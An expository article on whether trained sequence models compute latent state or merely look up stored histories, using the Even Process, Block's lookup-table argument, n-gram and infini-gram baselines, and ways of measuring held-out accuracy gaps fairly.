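# Whether Learned Models Carry Latent State Beyond Lookup of Observed History

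## What would it mean to carry state beyond the observed history?

A sequence model is a program that takes in items one at a time, such as words, sensor readings or moves in a game, and at each step predicts the next item or chooses an action. Most are now neural networks, which contain large arrays of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example sequences. When the trained network runs, each input produces another set of numbers inside it, called activations. The activations at a given moment are the network's hidden state, "hidden" only in the sense that they do not appear in the output. The network's observed history is everything it has received and visibly produced up to that moment.

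A network that does well on such a task may have learned to reduce the history to the few facts that matter for what comes next, or it may simply have stored many histories together with what followed them. Both methods give good predictions on familiar material, so researchers score models on held-out episodes, which are complete runs of the task kept out of training. If the two methods differ anywhere, they should differ on held-out histories unlike any in the training data.

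### A process with two conditions

A small artificial process illustrates the difference. It has two conditions, A and B, and emits a 0 or a 1 at every step. In A it emits 0 with probability 0.7 and stays in A, or emits 1 with probability 0.3 and moves to B. In B it always emits 1 and returns to A. Every episode starts in A. An observer sees only the digits, which in a typical episode might begin 001100011110.

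The 1s come in pairs, so any run of 1s between two 0s has even length. The best possible predictor counts the 1s since the last 0, or since the start if no 0 has appeared. After an even count, the process is in A and the next digit is 0 with probability 0.7. After an odd count, it is in B and the next digit is certainly 1. Information theorists call this the Even Process, and *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) defines it with a general probability p in place of 0.7.

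### Three claims about a trained model

Suppose a network has learned to predict these digits well. The claim that it "has state" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the network retrieves stored cases. In effect, it keeps a list of training histories and their outcomes, and for a new history it outputs the outcome of whichever stored case matches in whole or in part. If such a network receives a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, its list probably does not contain that history, because only about one 0 in 230 million is followed by a run that long. The network must then use a shorter match, such as the last ten digits, but ten 1s in a row occur in both conditions.

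A stronger claim is that the network computes a latent state, a variable inside the model that summarises the history but does not itself appear in it. Here one bit would be enough. It would be set to "even" at each 0 and flip at each 1. After a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, the bit would be "odd", and the network would predict correctly whether or not training had included such a run.

The strongest claim is that a model has private state, which is latent state holding information that the observed history does not determine. For example, a network that generates the digits instead of predicting them could sample each digit one step before showing it. During that step, the network would hold a 0 or a 1 that nobody could work out from the digits shown so far.

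One model can fit more than one of these descriptions. It might match common histories against stored cases and compute a summary for rare ones, and it could also use a random draw with either mechanism.

### What a hidden state can add to the history

If a network uses no random numbers, its hidden state z is a fixed function of the observed history h, written z = f(h). This holds for the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that when a transformer reads from left to right, its hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that position. Anyone with the weights and the history could recompute z, so z cannot contain anything that h lacks.

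*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sets out the exact form of this point in information theory, the data processing inequality. For any Z computed from the history H, I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; H), where I(W; H) is the mutual information between a feature W of the world and H, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) applies the inequality to forecasting. No feature extraction, compression or truncation of the available data can raise the limit on how well anyone could predict. A transformation leaves that limit unchanged only if it keeps everything relevant to the future. In the two-condition process, the even/odd bit does this, but a record of the last ten digits does not.

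Transformers lose none of the observed history either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, no two different prompts give a standard transformer the same hidden state at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two identical in any model they tested. Given the hidden states at every position of one layer, their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, a small language model, without error. A transformer's hidden state therefore encodes the whole history, so finding a fact about the past in it doesn't show that the network has summarised anything.

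Recurrent networks, by contrast, carry a fixed number of activations from step to step and cannot reread earlier inputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that D activations of b bits each allow at most 2^(bD) distinct hidden states. For 512 activations of 32 bits, the limit is 2^16,384, so some strings of 16,385 binary digits must share a hidden state. A recurrent network must eventually merge some histories, but this limit doesn't guarantee that it merges the right ones.

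For a deterministic network, then, "beyond lookup" has to refer to how the network organises and uses the information in the history, not to any information beyond it. This organisation matters because the inequality ignores how much computation is needed to use that information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that a deterministic transformation can greatly increase the information usable by an observer with limited computing time. In the two-condition process, a mild example, a predictor given ten thousand 1s in a row has to count them before making a prediction, but it can read the answer directly from the even/odd bit.

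Some models draw random numbers as they run, so the equation for them becomes z = f(h, u), where u is the random draw. In *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, Huang (2026) analyses a family of networks whose encoder, the part that turns observations into an internal representation, outputs a probability distribution over latent states instead of a single value. Two copies of such a network can receive the same history and end up in different latent states. A deterministic encoder is the special case in which the distribution shrinks to a point.

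Sampling gives a model private state in any interesting sense only if the draw persists and later affects what the model does. A network may instead draw afresh at every step and discard the result. The data processing inequality covers random transformations as well as deterministic ones, so even a persistent private draw cannot improve the model's forecasts of an outside world that the draw does not influence. It can, however, improve someone else's forecast of the model. A person who could read the generator's early pick would know the next digit for certain, whereas the history alone often gives odds of 70 to 30.

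Whether state counts as private also depends on what the history includes. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value, called the seed. If the history includes the seed, the draw is a function of the history. The definition used here excludes the seed from the observed history, because the model neither received it as an observation nor visibly produced it.

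Imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions, raises the same issue. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) has to assume that the history determines the expert's current behaviour, which excludes experts who act on information the learner never receives. If a pilot steers by a gauge that is missing from the learner's recordings, the learner cannot recover its readings from any summary of those recordings.

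### The emulation argument

Observing a model's behaviour, for however long, cannot establish that it carries latent state. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* shows why by describing a machine for passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell machine from person. People can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined programmers listing every such string in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, his Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up. In Block's view the machine has "the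 intelligence of a toaster", even though it converses as sensibly as Aunt Bertha.

Block argued against defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, and he concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His construction can be used without taking up the question of intelligence. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, give a short proof that it works quite generally, including for systems whose internal state is random and changes over time.

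Any controller that acts over a finite set of possible histories can be replaced by a fixed table without changing the distribution over whole episodes. For each history h that can occur, the table gives q(a | h) = P(A = a | H = h), the probability that the controller takes action a after h, averaged over all the internal states it might then be in. The proof is by induction. The table and the controller choose the first action with the same probabilities, by the definition of q. If they have produced the same distribution of histories up to some later step, they also choose the next action with the same probabilities, and the environment, which is the same for both, responds with the same probabilities.

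Even the generator that picks its digits one step early can be replaced by a table. The table emits 0 with probability 0.7 after an even number of 1s, and emits 1 after an odd number. It never stores a digit in advance, yet its output follows exactly the same probabilities, so no number of transcripts would distinguish the two. Someone could distinguish them by looking inside between two steps, or by changing the stored digit and watching the output. Zou and Donz likewise conclude that researchers need either further observations of the internals or interventions on them to tell such mechanisms apart.

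#### How large the table would have to be

The proof shows that a table exists, but Zou and Donz note that it need not be compact or learnable. The usual reply is that a full table would be too large to learn from data. For the two-condition process, it needs a row for every possible history. There are 17,711 of these after 20 steps and about 9 × 10^20 after 100, and each further step multiplies the number by roughly 1.6. A million training episodes fill at most a million rows at any given length, and a table built from that data has no entries for the rest. The theorem avoids this problem by filling in q from the controller's true probabilities, which a learner working from a sample doesn't have.

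A lookup table for language would be far larger. Block estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and therefore 10^1500 strings of a hundred such sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. His answer to the objection that no such table could be built was that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is a good answer in an argument about how to define intelligence, but it does little to support the claim that a particular trained network works by lookup, because an actual lookup mechanism would have to fit in the network's weights and be learned from the training data.

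Block also considered a proposal to amend the definition so that intelligence would require sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He answered that this concedes the argument to him, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. Similarly, anyone who rejects the lookup explanation of a network on grounds of size is relying on facts about storage and training, not on behaviour alone.

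*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) provides some experimental support for the reply. On a task where the order of earlier events matters, a learner that kept separate entries for the histories it met built many more states than the task required and still solved it only in part. By contrast, a controller whose memory can take n values can sort the histories that end in a given observation into at most n classes.

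But size rules out only the complete table. Block pointed out that his machine could store its strings as a tree, so that strings with the same beginning share it, or could use just a few trees and some conversational tricks. The counterpart in machine learning is a table that matches only the last few observations, or the nearest stored case. Such a table is small, can be filled from ordinary data, and gives an answer for many histories that are not in that data. This is the lookup explanation that researchers have to take seriously, and how well it works varies by task.

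The restriction to finite histories matters because the even/odd bit works for episodes of any length, while a full-history table covers only histories up to the length of its longest row. No list of tests fixed in advance is guaranteed to reveal this difference. *Differentiable Exact Learning* proves that, for agents in an unbounded environment, no algorithm can compute a test length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement forever. Such an algorithm could also decide whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. Block answered the objection that his machine works only for tests of bounded length by pointing out that human lives are also finite.

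### Belief states and predictive sufficiency

The claim that a network has "summarised" its history needs a standard that a summary can fail to meet. The oldest such standard in this literature is the belief state, which consists of the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden conditions of the world, given the history h. It is written b(s) = p(s | h), where s is a condition such as A or B.

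An observer who has watched the two-condition process from the start always knows which condition it is in, but someone who joins in the middle may not. Over a long run the process spends 10/13 of its time in A, about 77%, so the newcomer starts by giving A that probability. If the first digit is a 0, the process was in A and has stayed there, so the newcomer is now certain. If it is a 1, the process either was in A and took the less likely branch, with probability 10/13 × 0.3 = 3/13, or was in B, also with probability 3/13. The newcomer now considers A and B equally likely. A second 1 returns the probability of A to 10/13, a third makes it even again, and this alternation continues until the first 0 shows that the process is in A.

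At each step the newcomer needed only the old belief and the new digit, and could have discarded everything earlier. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the belief state as a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once you know the belief state, knowing the rest of the history doesn't improve your predictions of the future. Any summary z has this property, called predictive sufficiency, if P(future | z, h) = P(future | z) for every history h.

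Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because the full record of observations and actions can serve as the state, and nothing could be more sufficient, as *Dual-Frontier* (2026) notes. A claim about latent state therefore has to include some compression, and the compressed variable has to support accurate prediction without access to the history, as *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) requires. Huang's procedure applies pressure to compress the state and checks whether older history still improves the predictions, which would show that the state has become too small.

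The smallest summary that passes puts two histories in the same group whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, call these groups causal states. They report that knowing the group is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past, and that no equally good predictor stores less information. For the two-condition process, *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) finds exactly two groups among infinitely long pasts, those with an even number of 1s since the last 0 and those with an odd number. One bit is enough to identify the group, but it carries only 0.78 bits of information on average because the process is in A more often than in B.

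The recipe has to group histories by everything that could follow, not just by the next digit. Consider a process that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever. Grouping histories by the next digit alone would merge the two positions that are followed by a 0. The resulting summary is enough to predict that 0, but not to predict whether another 0 or a 1 comes after it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* makes a similar point about actions, that a memory that distinguishes only what the expert would do now may be impossible to keep up to date.

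A summary of the history can be sufficient without representing a belief about hidden conditions. Wingate and Singh, in *Exponential Family Predictive Representations of State*, define state by statistics of future observations and use no hidden variables. In the two-condition process, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be a sufficient summary, since it is 0.7 in A and zero in B. A summary can also be simpler than the belief state if the task requires less information. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a recurrent network that Hennig and colleagues trained to predict rewards. Its activations were simpler than the full belief state and kept only what reward prediction required, although the belief state could still be approximately recovered from them. So a network without a tidy code for A and B may still have a latent state.

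A summary that predicts well does not always support good decisions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes sufficiency for prediction from sufficiency for decision-making. Suppose that two rooms look the same and always will, but only one gives a reward. A summary that merges them predicts what the agent will see just as well as one that keeps them separate, but it can't help the agent choose between them.

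The two-condition process is a useful test because one bit is enough to predict it perfectly, but no fixed number of recent digits is always enough. A window that contains a 0 reveals the condition, because one can count the 1s that follow it, but a window of all 1s never does. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) surveyed 1,132,613 small processes with six internal states and two output symbols, and concluded that as the number of states grows, most processes have some sequences that, like a run of 1s here, never reveal the state. It also stresses that observers still tend to find the state very quickly. In the two-condition process, ten consecutive digits are all 1s with probability 0.3^5, or about once in 400 windows. The rest of the time, a perfect predictor needs only the last ten digits.

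## How is a lookup baseline built from visible history?

A lookup baseline stores what followed each history in training and predicts the most frequent outcome. The researcher who builds one first chooses a key, the part of the history that the table will match on. A program then goes through the training episodes and counts, for every key, how often each outcome came next. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the table's probabilities:

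P(x | key) = count(key followed by x) / count(key)

Most builders then smooth these estimates, because one or two observations give an unreliable estimate, and add a fallback for keys that never occurred in training. They then score the table on the same held-out episodes as the network. For a fair comparison, the researcher should build the table and train the network from the same training episodes, and choose settings such as key length without looking at the held-out episodes.

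Language researchers have used such tables for decades and call them n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts a token (a word or part of a word) from the n − 1 tokens before it, so a last-k table is an n-gram model with n = k + 1.

### Last-k tables

For the two-condition process, the last-1 table has only two rows. Over a long run, 7/13 of the digits are 0s, because the process spends 10/13 of its time in A and emits a 0 there with probability 0.7. After a 0 the process is in A, so the table predicts another 0 and is right with probability 0.7. After a 1 the process is equally likely to be in A or B, so the next digit is a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the table predicts 1. With unlimited training data its accuracy is

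7/13 × 0.7 + 6/13 × 0.65 = 8.8/13 ≈ 0.677.

A tracker is a predictor that is always given the true condition. It is right 70% of the time in A and every time in B, so it scores 10/13 × 0.7 + 3/13 × 1 = 10/13, or 0.769. No predictor that works from the history can score higher.

| Predictor | Rows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0.538 |
| Last-1 table | 2 | 0.677 |
| Last-2 table | 4 | 0.700 |
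| Last-3 table | 7 | 0.742 |
| Tracker | – | 0.769 |

The second digit helps because it separates 01, after which the process is certainly in B, from 11, after which it is more likely to be in A. The third digit separates 011, which always ends in A, from 111, which still leaves the condition open. (There are seven rows, not eight, because 010 never occurs.)

Longer keys soon remove most of the difference, because windows of all 1s become rare. The last-10 table has 232 rows and scores 0.7687, while the tracker scores 0.7692, a difference of about six correct predictions on ten thousand held-out digits.

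### Coverage, fallback and smoothing

A full-history table uses everything since the start of the episode as its key, so a row with enough observations predicts as well as the tracker. Its weakness is coverage, the share of held-out histories that already have a row.

Suppose coverage is 40%, every existing row has the right digit as its most frequent outcome, and the fallback for missing rows is the majority class, which is 0. If coverage is unrelated to the outcome, the table scores

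0.4 × 0.769 + 0.6 × 0.538 ≈ 0.63.

The last-1 table does better than that with two rows.

In this process, the real figure would be even lower, because coverage does depend on the condition. In A, the stored rows and the fallback both predict 0, so storing histories helps only in B, where the fallback fails. But a history that ends in B is less than half as likely as the same history with its last digit changed to 0 (0.3 against 0.7), so the training data are less likely to contain it.

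Assuming that every row has the right majority digit also overstates the table's accuracy, because many rows in a full-history table come from a single training case. In A, one stored outcome matches the next one with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, rather than 0.7. If every row held one case, the table would score 0.677 on the histories it covers and about 0.59 overall.

Counts from real text become sparse just as quickly. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built count tables from 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that a language model wrote. They stopped at n = 8, where 60% of the sequences in the data occurred only once.

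Smoothing corrects the overconfidence of such rows. The simplest method, add-λ, pretends that every outcome occurred λ extra times, so that with V possible outcomes

P(x | key) = (count(key followed by x) + λ) / (count(key) + λV).

If there are two possible digits and a history appears once in training, followed by a 1, add-λ with λ = 1 gives the next 1 a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. Add-λ never changes which outcome ranks first, so it doesn't affect accuracy. It matters when researchers score the probabilities themselves, because many such scores impose an infinite penalty when an outcome occurs that the table gave probability zero. Methods that blend in counts from shorter keys can also change the ranking, and therefore the accuracy.

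A smoothed table's accuracy depends on whether similar keys have similar outcomes. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* by generating artificial languages from random n-gram models, so they knew the true probabilities. Each predictor learned from 50,000 strings. In some languages, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, so one context gave no information about any other. The best count-based method beat the transformers on these languages. With five-symbol contexts and an alphabet of 16 symbols, its divergence from the true probabilities (zero is perfect) was 50, against 86 for the best transformer. In other languages, the probabilities came from features that many contexts shared. The tables were still slightly better when contexts were short, but with eleven-symbol contexts and an alphabet of 256 symbols, their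 divergence was 90 and the transformer's was 34. A network's advantage over a table therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

### Tables that back off

When a long key is missing from the table, falling back to the majority class ignores most of the history. A shorter key is often present, so the lookup can instead use backoff, which repeatedly drops the oldest item from the key until it matches an entry.

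The older of two versions shortens the key until the outcome under consideration has a non-zero count. Different outcomes may then draw on keys of different lengths, so their probabilities need a correction before they add up to one. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) shortens the key only until the key itself occurs in the data. All outcomes then come from one row, so their probabilities add up to one without correction.

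"Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" describes a lookup table with no limit on key length. The full table would be too large to write out, since even a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Its method instead stores the text itself with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows that position. All occurrences of a phrase are neighbours in this list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last.

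Liu and colleagues built the table from 360 billion tokens of training text and tested it on human-written documents. It put more than half of its probability on the correct next token 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram table built from the same data. When at least fifteen tokens of the context matched, accuracy passed 75%. Before the test, they removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, because the table could otherwise have contained the answers from another copy of the same page. They acknowledge that the choice of overlap threshold is partly a matter of judgement, since an identical sentence may be a leak or an ordinary quotation.

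However, the longest match does not always give the best prediction. In the two-condition process, the longest matching stretch of digits usually occurs only once or twice in the training data. It normally reaches back past a 0, which identifies the condition, but predictions from so few cases score only about 0.68, below the last-3 table. Das and colleagues found something similar in TinyStories, using a table that capped the match at n − 1 tokens and mixed in overall token frequencies. The table improved up to n = 4, then got worse and levelled off as exact matches became rare.

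Long runs of 1s cause a different failure. Suppose the longest run in the training data was twenty 1s, followed by a 0. If a held-out history ends in a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, the longest match is those twenty 1s, and their only recorded continuation is a 0. The table therefore predicts a 0 with 100% probability, although the next digit is certain to be a 1.

### Nearest neighbours and hand-built keys

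Nearest-neighbour retrieval does not need an exact match. It finds the stored histories most similar to the new one and returns their most common outcome, so it always gives a prediction. Its accuracy depends on how the builder measures similarity. Counting the positions where two histories differ works badly here, because 0111 and 0011 differ in only one digit but the first ends in B and the second in A. A good measure for this process would compare only the even/odd bit.

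A builder who knows this can use it directly as the key. The resulting table has two rows, "even" and "odd". It scores 0.769, the same as the tracker, and avoids the backoff table's error on long runs of 1s. It is still formally a lookup table, with keys, counts and a most frequent outcome for each key. But the procedure that turns a history into a key now computes the latent state. Because a table can contain the state in this way, the claim that a network beats lookup means little unless the researcher specifies the keys.

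Finding the right key is the hard part of building a lookup baseline. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) illustrates this with artificial languages in which hidden symbols generate the visible ones in layers. A table keyed on the last n − 1 tokens needs samples of every context of that length, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with n. A predictor that uses the hidden layers needs far less data. The learner isn't given those layers, but an ideal learner could reconstruct them from the correlations between visible tokens. When a key is built by hand, its designer has already done this work. The resulting table can test whether a particular summary of the history is enough to predict well, but not how well stored cases predict without such a summary.

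### How closely tables match language models

The tables described so far predict the next item. Researchers have also used such tables to predict what a language model will predict, which bears more directly on whether the model works by lookup.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers with a large set of rules that each look up the context in the training data in a different way. A rule may keep each recent token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For "the tired dog", one rule looks for exactly those words, another for "the dog", and a third for "the" and "dog" with any one word between them. Using up to seven tokens of context, the best-fitting rule matched the model's top choice for 79% of predictions on held-out TinyStories text and 68% on Wikipedia.

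It is easy to read too much into these figures, because Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's output. Chosen this way, the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would together match any predictor perfectly in the two-condition process. Nguyen was aware of the problem and also compared whole distributions, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule was 0.274, compared with 0.466 for a single backoff table, so the richer rules fit better. The backoff table, which uses one procedure fixed in advance, agreed with the model's top choice only 56.7% of the time on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions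 of the model's predictions, not explanations.

The fit also changes during training. Nguyen's model moved closer to the short-context rules early on and later moved away from them, while it kept approaching rules with six or seven tokens of context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Chang et al., 2025) reports a similar progression in small GPT-2 models, whose probabilities first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then tables with longer contexts.

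A table can also be built from the visible history itself. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with tables that counted only what had already appeared in the same prompt. Each prompt contained ten to twenty strings from an artificial language not included in training, and the transformers had to continue them. A small random machine with hidden states generated each language.

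On the first hundred symbols of each test prompt, the large transformer's predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.21 from a 3-gram table. They were further from an algorithm for inferring the hidden machine (0.31) and from the true probabilities (0.36). The closest match, at 0.16, was a small neural network that received only each symbol's frequency overall, after the last symbol, and after the last two symbols, and had learned how to weight these frequencies. This is good evidence that the transformer's predictions relied on short-context counts. It is weaker evidence against hidden-state tracking in general, since a hundred symbols may be too few to work out an unfamiliar machine, and the learned weighting goes beyond what a plain table does. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) followed this up by studying training, and found that learning nearly stalls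 at predictors that use counts from shorter contexts than the task requires.

More recent work has removed the limit on context and used larger models. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion weights) with full-context counts from their training text, the Pile. The table of counts used only contexts that occur in the Pile and never backed off to shorter ones. For 20% of the sample, the model's probabilities were almost identical to the table's, with a distance of at most 0.0056.

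Nearly every long context in the Pile occurs only once, so Izzo deliberately included many that recur, which means the 20% is not a rate for ordinary text. The matches were mostly boilerplate. For the largest model, the median context in the best-matching tenth occurred about 22,000 times, compared with twice in the worst-matching tenth. After a context that occurs once, the table gives all its probability to the one word that followed, while the model spreads its probability over many plausible words. Izzo attributes much of the mismatch on rare contexts to the table's poor estimates.

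Sparse counts cannot explain all of the difference between the models and the table, though. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the largest model differed more from the table when the next token was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Chance in training does not explain all of the difference either. Izzo compared models of the same size from different training runs, and at the larger sizes they differed less from each other than from the table.

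*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also uses the unlimited-context table to measure memorisation, by taking the rank correlation between the probabilities that the table and a model assign to the answers to questions. A high correlation does not establish that the model uses lookup, because the table's and the model's predictions can both reflect the same regularities. For example, in the two-condition process, a network that tracks the condition makes the same prediction as a last-10 table on more than 99% of steps.

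Comparing predictors with equal context helps separate what information they have from how they use it. Das and colleagues gave count tables and neural language models the same window of up to 32 tokens. At longer windows, the tables did much worse than the transformers. Because both had the same context, the difference must come from how each predictor generalises from its training data.

A model can also combine lookup with learned computation. *The COUNT* (2026) attaches a fixed table to a language model. For each stored context, the table holds the few most frequent next tokens and their scores. The model receives a weighted combination of these tokens as an extra input, so part of its input comes from a lookup by design.

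Every table built from a training collection has difficulty with instructions that are not in the collection. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to four language models, one of them in two modes, without giving examples of correct output. They chose rules under which familiar word patterns would often lead to a wrong answer. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instruction, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A table of which words usually follow which explains those answers poorly, but the experiment does not show what the models compute instead.

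## What can a gap in held-out accuracy show?

Researchers often cite a gap in held-out accuracy as evidence that a model has learned latent state. The gap is the model's accuracy minus the lookup baseline's, on episodes that neither has learned from. It can have several causes, which can be separated with a little algebra.

Let R(p) be the expected error of a predictor p, meaning the share of held-out predictions that it gets wrong on average. Let R*(V) be the lowest expected error that any predictor could reach using only the information V. A table's key covers some window of the history, whereas the model may use all of it. Adding and subtracting R*(window) and R*(history) gives

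R(table) − R(model) = [R*(window) − R*(history)] + [R(table) − R*(window)] − [R(model) − R*(history)].

Since accuracy is one minus error, the left side is the accuracy gap. On the right, the first bracket is the error added by leaving history out of the table, which depends on the task and the window but not on any model. The second is the table's estimation error, which comes from missing rows, rows with too few cases and a poor fallback. The last is the model's error above the minimum, which makes the gap smaller. None of the brackets can be negative.

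In the two-condition process, the minimum error R*(history) is 3/13, or 0.231, and a perfect tracker reaches it. With unlimited training data, the last-1 table makes the best possible use of its one digit and has no estimation error, so the tracker's lead of 0.092 comes entirely from the history that the table leaves out. The full-history table with 40% coverage uses the whole history as its key, so its deficit of 0.138 is entirely estimation error. It has no row for the other 60% of histories and predicts 0 by default. If each of its rows also held only one training case, this estimation error would grow to about 0.175.

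Neither explanation involves a latent state. The last-10 table, which only matches stored strings of ten digits, also leads the last-1 table by 0.092. More training episodes would shrink the 0.138 gap without changing how either predictor works. A model can also have latent state and show no gap. If a network computed the even/odd bit but got it wrong on a random 17% of steps, its accuracy would be 0.677, level with the last-1 table.

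*Kairos* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, gives an exact formula for the cost of missing history when errors are squared:

R*(window) − R*(history) = E[(m_history − m_window)²].

Here m_history and m_window are the best predictions from the full history and from the window, and E is the average over histories. Suppose the window is one digit and the prediction is the probability that the next digit is 0. After a 0, the last digit identifies the condition, so both predictions are 0.7. After a 1, the full history gives 0.7 or 0 with equal probability, while the last digit alone gives 0.35, so the squared difference is always 0.1225. Since 6/13 of digits are 1s, the average squared difference is about 0.057. For a ten-digit window, it is about 0.0002.

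*Kairos* uses this result to argue that robots need a persistent internal memory, but notes that the theorem concerns the information available to a model, not the type of network. A transformer that rereads the whole history at every step avoids the penalty without carrying a summary forward.

On most real tasks nobody knows R*, so researchers can't calculate the brackets, but they can change them. More training data reduces the table's estimation error but doesn't change the error from missing history. Giving the model and the table the same window, as Das and colleagues did, removes that second error. A gap on its own supports only the conclusion that the model predicts better than this table, with this key and this much training data, on episodes like these.

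### Making the comparison fair

Researchers should assign whole episodes to either training or testing. If they split the data by single steps or short windows instead, a predictor may be trained on one part of an episode and tested on another. Han and Qu (2026), in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, cut each sequence into four windows, then used some windows to fit a probe and others to test it. They acknowledge that the score is optimistic because windows from one sequence could end up in both sets.

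Separate episodes can still contain the same histories. The two-condition process has only 13 possible histories of five digits, so every held-out episode begins with one that a large training set contains many times. On those histories a good table and a good model will make the same predictions, which hides any difference between them. Researchers should report accuracy separately for histories that have a row in the table and those that don't. They also need to look for near-duplicates, since an exact-match search won't pair histories that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

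Differences in capacity can also make the comparison unfair. *Beyond Prediction Gain* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a predictor with an extra input may have greater capacity, and may score better for that reason alone. The usual remedy is to use the same type of predictor and fitting procedure for every set of inputs, and to compress the inputs to the same width where possible. A table and a neural network have no common measure of capacity, so researchers have to give them equal training data instead.

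Accuracy can miss real differences because it depends only on each predictor's top choice. Suppose that condition A emitted 0 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7. Then 1 would be the more likely digit in both conditions, so a perfect tracker and a table with a single row would both always predict 1 and score 75%. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the digit that came next, so lower is better. It would distinguish the two predictors, because with natural logarithms the tracker would score 0.42 and the table 0.56.

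Predictions from one episode tend to succeed or fail together, so counting each step as an independent observation makes the uncertainty look too small. With 50 episodes of 40 steps, the confidence interval could be up to six times too narrow. The standard correction is to resample whole episodes with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the gap each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for random variation in the choice of test episodes but not in training, so researchers should also train the network several times from different random starting weights.

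Even a carefully measured gap depends on the baseline. The same perfect tracker beats the rule "always 0" by 0.231, the last-3 table by 0.028 and the last-10 table by less than 0.001. Gaps against a series of increasingly strong baselines are therefore much more informative than one gap against a weak baseline.

### The Latent Action Support Ratio

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues built several of these precautions into a score called the Latent Action Support Ratio (LASR), for models that learn from video without any record of the actions in it. Such a model compares successive frames and produces a latent action, a list of numbers meant to represent the action that led from one frame to the next. Adding the latent action to the current state often improves predictions. But the latent action may only encode how far the task has progressed, which also helps to predict the next movement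 in a recorded demonstration.

A step counter would cause the same confusion in the two-condition process. Every episode starts in A, so a 1 at the first step means the process is now in B, while a 1 at any later step could leave it in either condition. Adding the step number to the last-1 table would therefore slightly improve its log loss, even though the step number is not the even/odd bit.

LASR compares three predictors, which Zhou and colleagues call routes. The state route receives only the current state. The latent route receives the state and the latent action. The control route receives the state and some variable that is not an action, such as progress through the episode. All three predict the same target, and the score is

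LASR = E_latent / min(E_state, E_control),

where each E is a route's error on held-out episodes. A score below 1 means that the latent route beat both of the others. The comparison with the state route follows conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline, and the control route makes the test stricter.

Zhou and colleagues tested LASR on 2,048 transitions between consecutive frames, taken from 49 recorded demonstrations by ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They spread half the transitions evenly across the demonstrations and chose the other half as hard cases, in which the robot's state was similar to one in another demonstration but its action was different. They used linear models to predict the recorded action and the change in the robot's state, each a list of 14 numbers.

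The team divided the episodes into five groups. In each round they fitted the predictors on three groups, chose the control variable on a fourth, and tested on the fifth. The candidate controls were progress and episode identity. Identity can't help on an episode absent from training, and the team chose progress in every round, so in practice the robot test had one control.

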